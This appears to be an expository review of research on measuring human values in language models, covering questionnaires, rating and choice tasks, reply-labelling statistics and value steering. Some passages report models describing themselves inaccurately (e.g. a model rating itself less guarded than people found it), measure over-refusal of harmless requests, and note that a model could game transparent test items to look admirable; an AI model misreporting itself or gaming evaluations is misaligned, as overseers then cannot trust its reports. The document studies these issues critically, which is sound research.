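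In the rating task, the model saw one response at a time and rated how similar the response was to its own thoughts. In the choice task, it picked between two responses and saw every pair in both orders. In the free-answer task, it saw no responses and wrote briefly what should be done and why. Each configuration also answered the 40-item PVQ, whose portraits are unrelated to the situations.

The three tasks could give different results even for the same situation. In a case about a divorce, GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to advice about personal growth and a support network. When it had to choose between responses, it picked a different one in all eight comparisons that included it. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended getting a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources.

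Ratings and choices can be compared without value labels by counting how often a model chose the response it had rated higher. Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers, and in all 17 the two agreed more often than chance. Ten of these also met every condition the researchers had set in advance for reporting the result. Their median agreement was 73 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. On the Value Portrait situations, the median for all 17 was only 62 per cent.

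To compare values, the researchers used a scorer that rated each supplied response and each free answer on the ten values. They built a rating profile by giving more weight to responses that the model rated higher, and a choice profile from the differences between chosen and rejected responses. Across the 17 configurations with complete data, these were the median rank correlations between profiles:

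- .73 between ratings and choices;
- .43 between ratings and free answers;
- .50 between choices and free answers.

The correlation between ratings and choices ranged from −.38 to .95 across configurations. In the 14 configurations where the researchers could compare the PVQ with free answers, the median correlation between the two was only .04.

The table ranks the values in the average profile for each task, with 1 the highest. The averages cover 14 configurations for the PVQ, 18 for ratings, 23 for choices and 34 for free answers, so some of the differences between tasks may come from which models are included.

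| Value | PVQ | Ratings | Choices | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Power ranks near the bottom in every column, but conformity rises from ninth on the PVQ to the top three in every other column. Universalism falls from second on the PVQ to ninth in free answers. The scorer found universalism in fewer than 5 per cent of free answers, but those answers nearly always supported it, so the low rank doesn't mean that the models wrote against it. The scorer found self-direction in 28 per cent of free answers, and those answers were much more mixed in their support.

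A free-answer profile therefore depends both on which values the situations bring up and on how the model treats those values. The leading value was benevolence in Value Portrait, conformity in the everyday dilemmas, and security in the other two collections.

Part of the gap between .73 and the lower correlations also comes from the design. Rating and choice profiles use the same responses with the same value scores, so a response the scorer mislabels distorts both in the same way. Free answers are new texts with their own scoring errors. Unreliable scoring would lower the correlations further. If rating profiles had a reliability of .80 and free-answer profiles .50, the attenuation formula gives a correlation of only .63 even if the two tasks expressed identical values.

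The order of the responses affected choices in all 18 configurations for which Chetvergov and colleagues had enough data. Because every pair appeared in both orders, a model that responded only to the content would choose the first response half the time. Ministral 8B chose it 66 per cent of the time and Llama 3 8B 39 per cent. Models chose the first response more often in ten configurations and the second in eight, so no single correction would work for all models. A test that uses only one order can therefore misidentify which response a model prefers.

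The researchers also paired each model's free answer with the supplied responses. All 17 configurations that met the reporting conditions preferred their own answers. The median score was .79 on a scale from −1 (always choosing the supplied response) to +1 (always choosing their own). This consistent preference need not come from a value. A model may prefer its free answer because it can weigh several considerations, while some supplied responses only briefly describe an action. A model may also favour wording that resembles what it would write.

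Chetvergov and colleagues do not merge the tasks into one value profile. They had decided in advance to claim that two tasks share a profile only if at least 80 per cent of the data were usable in every collection, and no configuration met this condition. Their main scorer found no value in 47 per cent of the free answers, and other scorers often labelled the same answer differently. These results therefore leave a shared profile unproven, but they do not refute it. A model's free answer did resemble its rating profile for the same situation slightly more than its profile for a random one, with a median gain of .07 on a similarity index where identical profiles score 1.

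### Questionnaire answers and the probability of a reply

A researcher can also measure what a model tends to write without collecting free answers, by calculating how likely the model is to write a given reply. This probability is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word or word fragment. Song and colleagues calculated it for each Value Portrait reply in their eight models. They scored each value by averaging the logarithms of these probabilities over the replies assigned to that value.

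Value rankings from the 40-item and 21-item versions of the PVQ correlated at .74. The ranking based on probabilities correlated at only .31 with the 40-item version and .28 with the 21-item version. Its correlation with the 40-item version ranged from −.08 for a Qwen 3 model to .72 for a Qwen 2.5 model. The gap was smaller on an index that gives more weight to the highest-ranked values. On that index, the two questionnaires agreed at .91, and the probabilities agreed with them at about .80.

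The probabilities of replies assigned to the same value were also no more similar than those of randomly grouped replies. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the models may lack the stable dispositions that their questionnaire answers suggest.

But their probability scores have weaknesses too. Longer replies are generally less probable because they contain more words, and the published formula doesn't correct for length. GPT-4o wrote all the replies, so the scores also reflect how closely a model's style resembles GPT-4o's. The researchers describe including replies whose ratings correlated with a value at .3 or above, or at -.3 or below. Unless they reversed the scoring for the negative correlations, a model would score higher on benevolence if it was likely to write replies that benevolent people reject. Any of these problems could hide values that a model did express in its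 writing.

Prompts that gave the models a demographic identity produced a similar split. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as, for example, an elderly or right-wing person, and compared the changes with European survey data. PVQ scores changed in the same direction as the human data in 62 of 80 comparisons, while the probabilities did so in only 40, as expected by chance. The changes on the PVQ were about three times as large as the differences between real groups. A researcher who looked only at the questionnaire would conclude that the models imitate these groups well but somewhat exaggerate their differences.

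### Self-descriptions and observed behaviour

Questionnaires written for people may cover the wrong topics for language models. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about tendencies of AI assistants, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The answers of 25 models formed five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. None of these is a Schwartz value, but the study tests whether a model's description of itself predicts what it does, and value questionnaires also depend on that.

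Contreras collected 2,500 answers to 20 ordinary prompts. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 answers on the five traits, and three language models rated all of them. The self-descriptions were very consistent, with alphas of at least .93. Yet their average correlation with the human ratings was .09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −.07 to .18. The people and the three language models agreed with each other much more closely, at .51, so there were real differences in behaviour to detect.

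The clearest example is guardedness, the trait on which human ratings of the models were most reliable (.62), yet those ratings correlated at −.14 with the models' self-descriptions. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Ratings and self-descriptions agreed noticeably only on verbosity (.40), and even self-described verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12). Correcting for unreliability left the correlations for the other four traits between −.18 and .26.

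With only 25 models, the result for any single trait is imprecise, and 20 prompts are a small sample of behaviour. But the self-descriptions were also inconsistent with each other. Contreras wrote two kinds of item for each tendency, direct statements to rate and short scenarios with four options. The models' rankings on the two kinds were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07.

The questionnaire's responsiveness scale would have looked valid if Contreras had checked it only against ratings by language models. Self-described responsiveness correlated at .53 with those ratings but at only .18 with ratings by people, a difference that just reached statistical significance.

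### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values that seven models stated with the actions they chose. The researchers combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work or religion, to get 132 scenarios. For each scenario and each of 56 values from Schwartz's work, such as loyalty and social power, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. The researchers asked the seven models how far they agreed with a value in a scenario, and separately asked them to choose between the two actions.

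The paper reports substantial misalignment, with average F1 scores from .18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to .56 for GPT-4o-mini. But the stated value and the chosen action conflicted in only 14 to 19 per cent of cases. Both figures are correct. F1 here measures agreement on the rarer answer, "disagree", and ignores every case in which a model both agreed with a value and chose the matching action. Suppose the two answers match as "agree" in 80 of 100 cases, match as "disagree" in 5 and conflict in 15. They match 85 per cent of the time, but F1 is only .40:

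F1 = (2 × 5) / (2 × 5 + 15) = .40

Matching 85 per cent of the time is weaker evidence of consistency when most answers are "agree", because many matches would occur by chance. Shen and colleagues put the share of "agree" answers at roughly 70 to 80 per cent, and two unrelated sets of answers with that share would match 58 to 68 per cent of the time. Most of the models therefore showed some connection between stated values and choices. GPT-3.5-turbo is a possible exception. In 1,385 of its 1,421 conflicts, it disagreed with a value and then chose the action that expressed it. This would happen if it nearly always chose that action, whatever it had said about the value.

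Some conflicts may come from the wording of the actions. In one example, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group publicly rather than show them "unwavering support". A person can be loyal without supporting a group in everything, so these answers are consistent. In another, a model rejected social power but chose to make decisions for a team and enforce deadlines, which many people would call ordinary management. People from the relevant cultures checked 90 of the generated texts for Shen and colleagues and judged 88 per cent of the actions correct. That leaves an error rate of around 12 per cent, which is nearly as large as the rate of conflict.

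The study also provides little evidence of what models do, because choosing between two written actions is still a way of answering a questionnaire. The models' freely written advice could differ from both their statements and their choices.

### Invalid tests, or no single set of values

Faults in the tests could explain much of the disagreement. The studies contain order effects, uncertain value labels, probabilities that depend on length, and actions that overstate the value they are meant to show. If these faults are the main cause, scores from different methods should agree better as researchers remove them. In STONIC, the correlations of .43 and .50 between free answers and the other tasks might be higher with a better scorer, since the one used missed so much of the text.

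Measurement error is a less convincing explanation for Contreras's results. The self-descriptions were reliable, human raters could see differences between the models, and correcting for unreliability changed the results little for four of the five traits. Contreras suggests that training shapes how models describe themselves without making their behaviour match. A model could then be consistent in how it describes itself and in how it behaves, with neither predicting the other. Researchers have yet to show this mismatch for Schwartz's values with equally good measurements of behaviour.

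A gap between what a model says and what it does doesn't by itself show that the model has no values. Psychologists have long documented such gaps in people, who may care about the environment and still fail to recycle. We can argue that these people hold the value because it is linked to their other choices. In language models, such links are mostly unproven or weak.

A model can have stable preferences without having a single set of values. It might reliably favour security in advice about AI systems and conformity in everyday dilemmas. But Schwartz's values apply across situations, so preferences tied to one topic or answer format wouldn't count as values in his sense. Averaging them into one profile would be a mistake, even if a researcher had measured each one accurately.

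Training experiments could help separate the two explanations. A researcher could train a model to write more benevolent advice, without showing it any ratings or choices, and then test it on new situations in all three tasks. If benevolence rose in every task, and other admirable values rose less, a shared cause would become more plausible. If only the writing changed, even though the rating and choice tests had detected differences in benevolence elsewhere, the result would favour separate habits. Until such evidence exists, a researcher can't use a model's PVQ profile to predict what it will write.

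## What does it mean for a text to carry a value?

A researcher who labels a text "benevolence" may mean either of two things. Under the reader criterion, a text carries a value if informed readers say that it expresses that value. Under the holder criterion, a text carries a value if people tend to agree with the text more when they hold that value more strongly. A text can meet one criterion and fail the other, so a generator that does well on one may do badly on the other.

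### Naming a value, approving of it and expressing it

Suppose the woman whose neighbour has broken a leg gets the reply, "Kindness to neighbours is overrated." This reply mentions something close to benevolence but rejects it. The reply "Benevolence is important" endorses the value but doesn't help with her question. "Do her shopping this week, because she's in pain and you can spare an hour" doesn't mention the value, yet most readers would recognise benevolence in both the advice and the reason.

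Researchers who use the reader criterion therefore need to judge both whether a value is present in the text and whether the text is for or against it. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, trained a separate classifier for each judgement and ran both on posts from over 11,000 Reddit forums. The atheism forum was among those where tradition came up most, but its posts were mostly against tradition, so measuring presence alone would have wrongly placed the forum among tradition's strongest supporters.

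A text meets the holder criterion only if people who hold the value more strongly agree with the text more. Agreement alone is not enough, because nearly everyone would agree that benevolence is important, including people who usually put their own success first. *Value FULCRA*, a collection of labelled chatbot replies, includes a question about what a contract killer costs and a reply that hiring one is illegal and can have serious consequences. A reader could reasonably say that the reply supports conformity and security. But if almost every rater agrees with it, their ratings hardly vary and can't correlate with any value.

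### How Value Portrait labels a reply

Han and colleagues built Value Portrait on the holder criterion, labelling each reply by who agreed with it. They recruited 681 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to rate its 520 question-reply pairs. An average of 46 people rated each pair.

Raters used a six-point scale to compare each reply with their own thoughts. They filled in the PVQ and a short personality questionnaire last, so that the portraits would not influence their ratings. Han and colleagues excluded people who failed more than two attention checks, finished in under six minutes, gave the same answer throughout a questionnaire, or answered related items inconsistently.

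For each pair, the researchers ranked the raters by how much they agreed with the reply and by their score on each of ten values, then correlated the agreement ranking with each value ranking. This gave 5,200 correlations across 520 pairs. Of these, 549 were statistically significant (p < .05) and above .3 or below −.3. The researchers used only the positive ones to assign replies to a value's scale.

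The table shows four of the replies. The second column contains plausible interpretations based on Schwartz's definitions, not data from the study.

| Reply | Plausible reading | Correlations with raters' values |
|---|---|---|
| To a lonely person: contact family, old friends or colleagues | Benevolence | Achievement +.49, tradition −.40, power +.37, benevolence −.34 |
| To "What is love?": a feeling and an action that needs constant nurturing | Benevolence | Universalism −.38, power +.33, benevolence −.31, stimulation +.31 |
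| To a bored impulse buyer: seek thrills in free adventures | Stimulation | Hedonism +.35, security −.34, stimulation +.28 |
| To a student whose friend takes drugs: ask a trusted adult to step in | Conformity or security | Conformity +.53, self-direction −.36, security +.11 |

The criteria roughly agree on the last reply but give opposite results on the first. A model that agrees with the advice to contact old friends gets higher achievement and power scores, although the advice mentions neither success nor control. Perhaps ambitious people think of old friends and colleagues as useful contacts, but nobody could learn that from the reply itself.

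A text can also fail by exaggerating a value. When Han and colleagues told GPT-4o to express power in answer to the same question about loneliness, it recommended joining influential circles and gaining recognition to raise one's social standing. Any reader would recognise power in that reply, but a person who wants status may not want to sound like a caricature. The researchers found the reply forced and exaggerated, and they think this weakened its correlation with the raters' power scores.

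### How many of the correlations arose by chance

Some of the 549 correlations would have appeared even if no reply carried any value. The usual test converts a correlation r from n raters into a t value:

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²) = .3 × √44 / √.91 = 2.09

When agreement and a value are unrelated, t falls outside ±2.09 about 4.3 per cent of the time. About 220 of the 5,200 correlations would therefore pass this threshold by chance. Two and a half times as many passed, so the raters' values do predict their agreement with some replies. But as many as two-fifths of the correlations that passed could be due to chance, and we can't tell which from the published figures.

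Even the old-friends reply's correlation of .488 could be due to chance. A correlation at least that strong, in either direction, has a probability of about .0006 in a single test, so chance alone would produce about three among 5,200 tests.

The tests also depend on one another, since each person rated about 35 replies and the ten value scores are related. This leaves the expected number at 220 but makes the actual number less predictable. Han and colleagues could measure this variation by shuffling the value profiles among the raters many times and counting how many correlations pass each time.

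Han and colleagues also argue that the correlations are not random because they fit the Schwartz circle. Many replies correlated with more than one value. Pairs of values were on average 1.59 steps apart on the circle when their correlations had the same sign, and 3.54 steps apart when the signs differed. Schwartz's theory predicts this pattern, but meaningless text would also produce it, because the pattern comes from the raters' questionnaires. People who score high on achievement tend to score high on power, so a reply whose ratings correlate with achievement by chance will probably correlate with power as well.

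### How many real correlations the method misses

Han and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a correlation of .3 with 80 per cent power, meaning that four out of five true correlations of that size would be significant. This requires more raters than they had. A standard approximation is

number of raters = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)², where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Detecting a correlation of .3 (Fisher's z = .31) with 80 per cent power requires about 85 raters. A sample of 46 has that much power only for correlations of about .4 or larger.

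Adding raters would not solve the whole problem, because Han and colleagues also require the observed correlation to reach .3. A sample correlation falls below the true one about half the time, so a reply with a true correlation of exactly .3 would pass about half the time with 46, 85 or 1,000 raters. With 85 raters, they could drop this rule and keep every significant positive correlation, meaning any above about .21.

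The table shows how the rule works with 46 raters, counting only positive correlations. The figures come from the same approximation.

| True correlation | Share of replies that pass | Average observed correlation of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | .35 |
| .1 | 9% | .36 |
| .2 | 24% | .38 |
| .3 | 50% | .40 |
| .4 | 77% | .44 |
| .5 | 94% | .51 |

The last column shows the effect of using the same data to select replies and to provide evidence for them. Among replies that pass the rule, those with no true correlation have an average observed correlation of .35, and those with a true correlation of .3 have an average of .40. An observed correlation in this range therefore does little to distinguish the two kinds of reply. Han and colleagues present the correlations of the selected replies as evidence of validity, but every selected reply has a correlation of at least .3 because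 the rule removed all the others. They could get a fair estimate by selecting replies with half of the raters and calculating the correlations with the other half.

Short value scales make good replies harder to find. Suppose the PVQ's average alpha of .57 is a fair estimate of the reliability of its two-item scales. By the attenuation formula, a reply whose ratings correlate .3 with the value itself would then have an expected correlation of only .3 × √.57, or .23, with the PVQ score, and would pass only about 30 per cent of the time. Even if people's ratings of the reply contain no error, their correlation with the value itself has to be about .4 for the expected correlation with the PVQ score to reach .3.

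When a two-item scale has an alpha of .57, its items correlate with each other at about .40. A reply that measured the value as well as a PVQ item does would correlate at about .48 with the two-item score, and would pass about nine times in ten. So the method finds most replies that are as informative as a PVQ item, but it misses many weaker ones.

The complete scales can still be useful for people despite these problems. Averaging many replies cancels some of the noise, so a power scale with several accidental replies could still separate people who value power from people who don't. The individual labels are less trustworthy, because a researcher who takes one reply from the scale as an example of power, or trains a classifier on the labels, loses the benefit of averaging.

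### What the audit of older labels found

Before building Value Portrait, Han and colleagues checked labels from two earlier collections. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built one of them, *ValueNet*, by searching a database of everyday situations for words related to each value. They showed paid workers one situation and the definition of one value, and asked how the situation would affect that value, with yes, no or unrelated as the possible answers. The researchers kept 21,374 situations on which at least three of four workers agreed.

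The other collection, from *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023), contains 5,000 labelled chatbot replies to questions designed to provoke harmful answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged, under five different prompts, whether each reply opposed, was unrelated to or aligned with each of the 58 specific values that make up Schwartz's ten. The majority answer became the label, and three people with master's degrees in psychology corrected the labels on which the five runs disagreed most.

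Han and colleagues drew 20 items at random from each collection and had 40 people respond to each item. For ValueNet, people said whether they would do or say what the item described. For FULCRA, they rated how likely they were to reply as the chatbot had. The researchers then correlated the answers with PVQ scores, as they later did for Value Portrait.

| | ValueNet | FULCRA |
|---|---|---|
| Items that correlated with at least one value | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
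| Items that correlated with the value on their label | 1 of 20 (5%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| 95% confidence interval for the share that match | 0.1% to 25% | 1% to 32% |

The confidence intervals, calculated here by the exact binomial method, are wide because the samples are small. Chance also explains much of the first row. Each item had ten tests, each with 40 raters and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. If the tests were independent, about 8 of 20 items would correlate with some value by chance, close to the 9 and 11 that Han and colleagues found.

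The audit still rules out a true correlation of .3 for every label, since about nine items in each sample should then have matched. If the true correlations were only .1, about two would match, and if they were zero, one match would be unsurprising. The labels are therefore poor predictors of who agrees with a text, but the results don't establish whether they predict it weakly or not at all.

Han and colleagues conclude that the labels that didn't match probably reflect annotators' biases and stereotypes. The evidence for this is weaker for FULCRA than for ValueNet. For ValueNet, Qiu and colleagues assume that people who hold a value will find actions with a positive label more desirable, and the audit tests this assumption directly. For FULCRA, Yao and colleagues label the values behind a reply. A refusal to help a criminal can express security even if people who care little about security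 would refuse too.

One of the audit's examples is also ambiguous. A ValueNet item about buying gifts from Amazon Prime had a universalism label, but people high in universalism were less likely to say they would do it. Han and colleagues suggest that the label is inconsistent, but ValueNet's labels can be negative. If the workers had marked the purchase as bad for universalism, the negative correlation would support their judgement.

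### The case for each criterion

The best argument for the holder criterion is that readers' ideas about other people can be wrong. A reader may think that ambitious people want advice about status, when they actually prefer to phone an old colleague. Test designers have long selected questionnaire items by how people answer them, partly to avoid relying on such guesses. It can also be harder to tell what these items measure, so a respondent who wants to look good is less sure which answer to give.

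Readers' own values affect their judgements as well. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, taught 1,079 Americans the 19 values of Schwartz's later theory and had them label social media posts. For eight of the values, including achievement and stimulation, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. Some posts also support more than one reading. The labellers agreed that "Not all disabilities are visible!" expresses concern for all people and has nothing to do with tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expresses humility. A panel of readers with similar values could agree on labels that other readers would reject.

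The holder criterion avoids that problem but has others. One is that a correlation can come from anything that differs between people who hold a value and people who don't. In the European survey data that Han and colleagues used, people aged 20 to 39 scored .33 above average on stimulation, and people over 80 scored .50 below. A reply recommending a new phone app might appeal mainly to younger people and so correlate with stimulation, even if the app only sorts receipts. Controlling for age would remove this correlation, but the researcher would have to think of every other such difference and control for it too.

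The criterion also relies on a questionnaire to identify who holds a value. Han and colleagues treat PVQ scores as their raters' true values, while acknowledging that people may lack insight into their own values or give socially desirable answers. If people who want to look good overstate their benevolence, replies that appeal to them will seem to carry benevolence.

The reader criterion has the advantage of matching how people use chatbots. The woman with the injured neighbour reads the reply and takes from it a reason to act. If that reason is fear of what the other neighbours will think, it matters little to her whether benevolent people in a survey would have agreed with the reply. Readers can also judge a single text, including one that everyone agrees with, and explain their judgement, whereas a correlation requires dozens of raters for each text and does not explain the result.

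Holding a value, agreeing with a text about it and writing about it are also different things. Borenstein and colleagues compared the values their classifiers found in Reddit forums from 32 countries with questionnaire scores from the same countries, and the average correlation was −.03. Within the United States, by contrast, forums for more religious states mentioned tradition more often (a correlation of .63). Reddit users are not a representative sample of their countries, and the researchers had to translate many of the posts, so the result near zero is weak evidence about either criterion. But it is still a reason not to infer a group's values from how often a topic appears in its writing.

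### Which use calls for which criterion

The choice depends on the conclusion a researcher wants to draw.

| Use of the text | Criterion | What the researcher has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Test items that people rate | Holder | People who hold the value more strongly agree more, in a new sample of raters |
| Test items that a language model rates | Holder, with evidence from models | Models that show more of the value elsewhere agree more |
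| Simulated answers to a questionnaire | Holder | The answers match those of real people with the same value profile |
| Training texts for a scorer | Reader, if the scorer is meant to detect what a text expresses | Readers who don't know the target value recognise it |
| Free writing by a steered model | Reader | Readers find the value in the text and say that the text supports it |

The second row is the hardest to satisfy, because people and models may agree with the same reply for different reasons. A person who values achievement highly may like the advice about old friends out of ambition, while a model may rate it highly because it is sensible advice for a lonely person. A researcher could treat the model's rating as a sign that it values achievement only if models that agree with this advice also favour success in their other choices and in their writing.

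For test items, researchers can apply both criteria by keeping only replies that readers recognise as expressing the value and that people who hold it agree with more than others do. This would remove the old-friends advice from the achievement scale and the caricature of a status seeker from the power scale. But it would also be easier to tell which value each remaining item measures, and a model trained to sound admirable could use that to choose its answers. The reader criterion is enough when researchers only want to know whether a generator followed an instruction to express benevolence.

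## How reliably do models write text that carries a specified value?

In the most direct test of a generator, only 9 of 80 texts met the holder criterion for the specified value. Studies that use the reader criterion report more success, but readers also see the specified value in much of what a model writes without any instruction.

### Eighty replies written to order

Han and colleagues first tried to have GPT-4o write each reply to express a given value, but later settled on replies without a target value. Their original instruction began, "You are a person deeply guided by this core value in life", then gave the value's name and definition. GPT-4o had to answer a user's question in 10 to 30 words and let the value show naturally, without naming it or quoting the definition.

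People's ratings correlated with the target value for 9 of the 80 replies (11.25 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 20 per cent), and with at least one of the ten values for 47. The interval is too narrow if replies to the same question tended to succeed or fail together, because the calculation treats replies as independent.

Nine hits are more than chance would produce. If Han and colleagues used the same rule as in their final benchmark, with about 46 raters per reply, a reply unrelated to its target would pass about 2 per cent of the time, giving about two hits in 80.

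Replies that GPT-4o wrote without a target value provide a stricter comparison. In the final benchmark, 10.6 per cent of the correlations between a reply and a value passed the threshold. If about half of these were positive, a randomly chosen value would match an untargeted reply about 5 per cent of the time. The confidence interval for the targeted hit rate also starts at about 5 per cent, so the instruction may have raised the hit rate fourfold or hardly at all.

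With so few raters, the test also misses many good replies. Under the same assumptions, nine hits would be typical if every reply had a true correlation of a little over .1 with its target, or if a fifth of the replies had a true correlation of .3 and the rest had none. A researcher could not safely use the target value as a label in either case.

Han and colleagues switched to varied replies without a target value. They asked GPT-4o for realistic but polarising replies of 25 to 50 words each. About 70 per cent of these correlated with at least one value, which the researchers describe as a marked improvement.

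The 70 per cent figure is the share of replies that correlated with any value, since these replies were not assigned one to carry. The comparable figure from the first trial is 59 per cent (47 of 80 replies), with a confidence interval from about 47 to 70 per cent. Both figures include many chance correlations. Each reply is tested against ten values, so a reply that carries none would still correlate with at least one about 36 per cent of the time if the tests were independent.

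Besides having a different target, the second prompt asked for longer replies and for controversial ones. A correlation can only appear if raters disagree about a reply, so this prompt gave Han and colleagues better material for a test whose labels come from people's answers. But it provides no evidence about whether GPT-4o can express power or tradition on request.

### What readers noticed in steered advice

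Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried to make a model's advice reflect the values of the person asking. They measured those values with the 57-item, 19-value version of the PVQ. For each question, a language model judged whether each value was irrelevant (0), partly relevant (0.5) or central (1). They then multiplied this by the user's centred score:

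priority of a value = user's centred score × relevance to the question

The two values with the highest priority were the target values. The prompt included their names and definitions, along with an instruction to follow these values without naming them. It also listed up to two relevant values that mattered less to the user.

In one example, a user is offered a funded six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors, but older neighbours rely on the user for medicine deliveries and the user's sister has newborn twins. The user's profile ranks achievement and self-direction near the top of their values. The model recommended staying at home without steering, but favoured the residency when the prompt included those two target values.

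To find out what readers notice, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had 51 people read ten responses each, five from the unsteered model and five from the model prompted with target values. For each response, readers rated the emphasis on three values relevant to the question and three that were not, from 1 (none) to 6 (very strong). Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta.

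| Values rated | Unsteered | Steered by prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target values | 4.44 | 4.62 | +0.19 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 | +0.01 |
| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

The differences are between unrounded averages. Only the first difference is statistically significant (p = .031), so the prompt raised the intended values and left the others almost unchanged.

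The rise is small compared with the differences between the rows. Readers rated the target values 1.21 points above the irrelevant ones without steering, and 1.38 points above them with it. Most of the emphasis they saw therefore came from the question. Almost any model will give advice about achievement and care to a user torn between a career and a family. Judging the instruction only by the target values' rating of 4.62 out of 6 would greatly overestimate its effect.

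The readers may also have been more likely than most people to see these values, because Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose the target values from each reader's profile. Epstein and colleagues found that, for at least some values, people who hold a value are more likely to see it in a text. This could raise the ratings of both steered and unsteered responses, so it would affect the 4.44 and the 4.62 more than the difference between them.

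The study doesn't give a hit rate by the reader criterion, because the readers rated values that Poole and Jahanbakhsh listed for them. A response can score 4.62 for achievement and still strike most readers as mainly about something else. A small change in rated emphasis can also accompany a complete change in the advice, as may have happened with the residency.

### Asking for more or less of a value

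A generator that writes test items or simulates people often needs to express a value at a particular strength. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VALUEFLOW* with ten models, 500 prompts and 32 values from four theories, including Schwartz's. For each value, they told a model to answer as somebody who strongly values it (+2), slightly values it (+1), slightly rejects it (−1) or strongly rejects it (−2). In a second version, they described the person through three sample texts of the required strength.

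Google's Gemma 3 27B then ranked each response among five reference texts with known scores. After three rankings, a statistical model gave the response a score from −10 to +10. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of steering as this score minus the score of the same model's unsteered response.

The models differed widely in how far instructions moved their answers. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved least, and they stayed close to their usual answers when told to reject benevolence or universalism. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved furthest in both directions. GPT-4.1, Qwen3, gpt-oss and Mistral Small 3.1 came in between. Gemma 3 was also the scorer, so its place in this order is less certain than the others'. The sample texts produced the same order but less extreme responses.

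These results show whether asking for more of a value leads to text with more of it, but not whether a model can reach a specified level, because +2 is a relative strength with no fixed place on the scale from −10 to +10. A generator could put its responses in the right order and still make all of them too strong.

The models were harder to control when Kim and colleagues specified several values at once. They combined pairs of similar values roughly as requested, but when given opposed values, they tended to follow one target and neglect the other. With five targets, the value set to +2 largely determined the result. For example, when universalism was set to +2 and benevolence to −2, benevolence ended up near neutral. That profile would be unusual in a person because the two values are neighbours on the Schwartz circle, but researchers who want to simulate unusual people need models that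 can produce such profiles.

### Prompting, activation steering and further training

Researchers can also steer a model without changing its prompt. In activation steering, they add a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the model's internal activations while it writes. They usually calculate the vector from the average difference between the activations for texts that express a value and for texts that don't. Further training changes the model more permanently. For each value, Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained a small add-on to the model on about 137 pairs of responses, which raised the probability of the response in each pair that expressed the value relative to the other.

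They compared these methods on scenarios in which two values conflict, using the profiles of 152 Americans. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each response expressed each value. The table shows the average rank correlation between the user's values and the values in the response, counting only values relevant to the scenario.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
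| No steering | .13 | .10 | .06 |
| Prompt with all 19 values | .29 | .40 | .21 |
| Prompt with target values | .37 | .54 | .35 |
| Activation steering | .34 | .34 | not tested |
| Further training | .38 | .25 | not tested |
| Activation steering and target prompt | .48 | .54 | not tested |
| Further training and target prompt | .52 | .59 | not tested |

In all three models, a prompt with two values worked better than one with the whole profile. The list of less important values contributed to this result. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed it in a smaller comparison, the correlation for Llama fell from .36 to .30. A researcher who wants text about achievement may therefore get better results by also telling the generator which values are less important.

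No single method was best. Further training matched the target prompt on Llama but did much worse on Qwen. Combining training with the prompt gave the highest correlation on both models. Adding activation steering to the prompt raised the correlation on Llama but left it at .54 on Qwen, though Poole and Jahanbakhsh searched less thoroughly for good steering settings on Qwen.

Responses from the combined methods got lower ratings for logic. GPT-4o rated the logic of the unsteered Llama responses at 4.00 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for the target prompt and 3.41 for training plus the prompt. For Qwen with activation steering and the prompt, the rating fell to 2.74. Human readers' ratings for Llama showed a smaller drop, from 4.10 for unsteered responses to 3.88 for training plus the prompt.

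Only GPT-4o-mini's ratings show that further training works better than prompting, because Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked people about value expression only in the unsteered and prompted responses. OpenAI models also wrote and labelled the training pairs, so the trained models may have learnt to write text that GPT-4o-mini, a related model, rates as expressing achievement or tradition.

### A larger effect on ratings than on writing

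*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares the values a model expresses unprompted with those it expresses when told to. The researchers collected 26,334 questions from real chatbot users and had models answer them, once without a value instruction and once with an instruction to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. From each set of answers, the researchers calculated a vector that they could add to the model's activations.

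They then used the vectors to steer Qwen2.5-7B while it completed the PVQ. The model either gave ratings on the usual six-point scale or wrote free answers, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10. The increases below are averages over ten values and five languages.

| Source of the vector | Increase in ratings (scale 1 to 6) | Increase in free answers (scale 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a value instruction | 2.21 | 1.04 |
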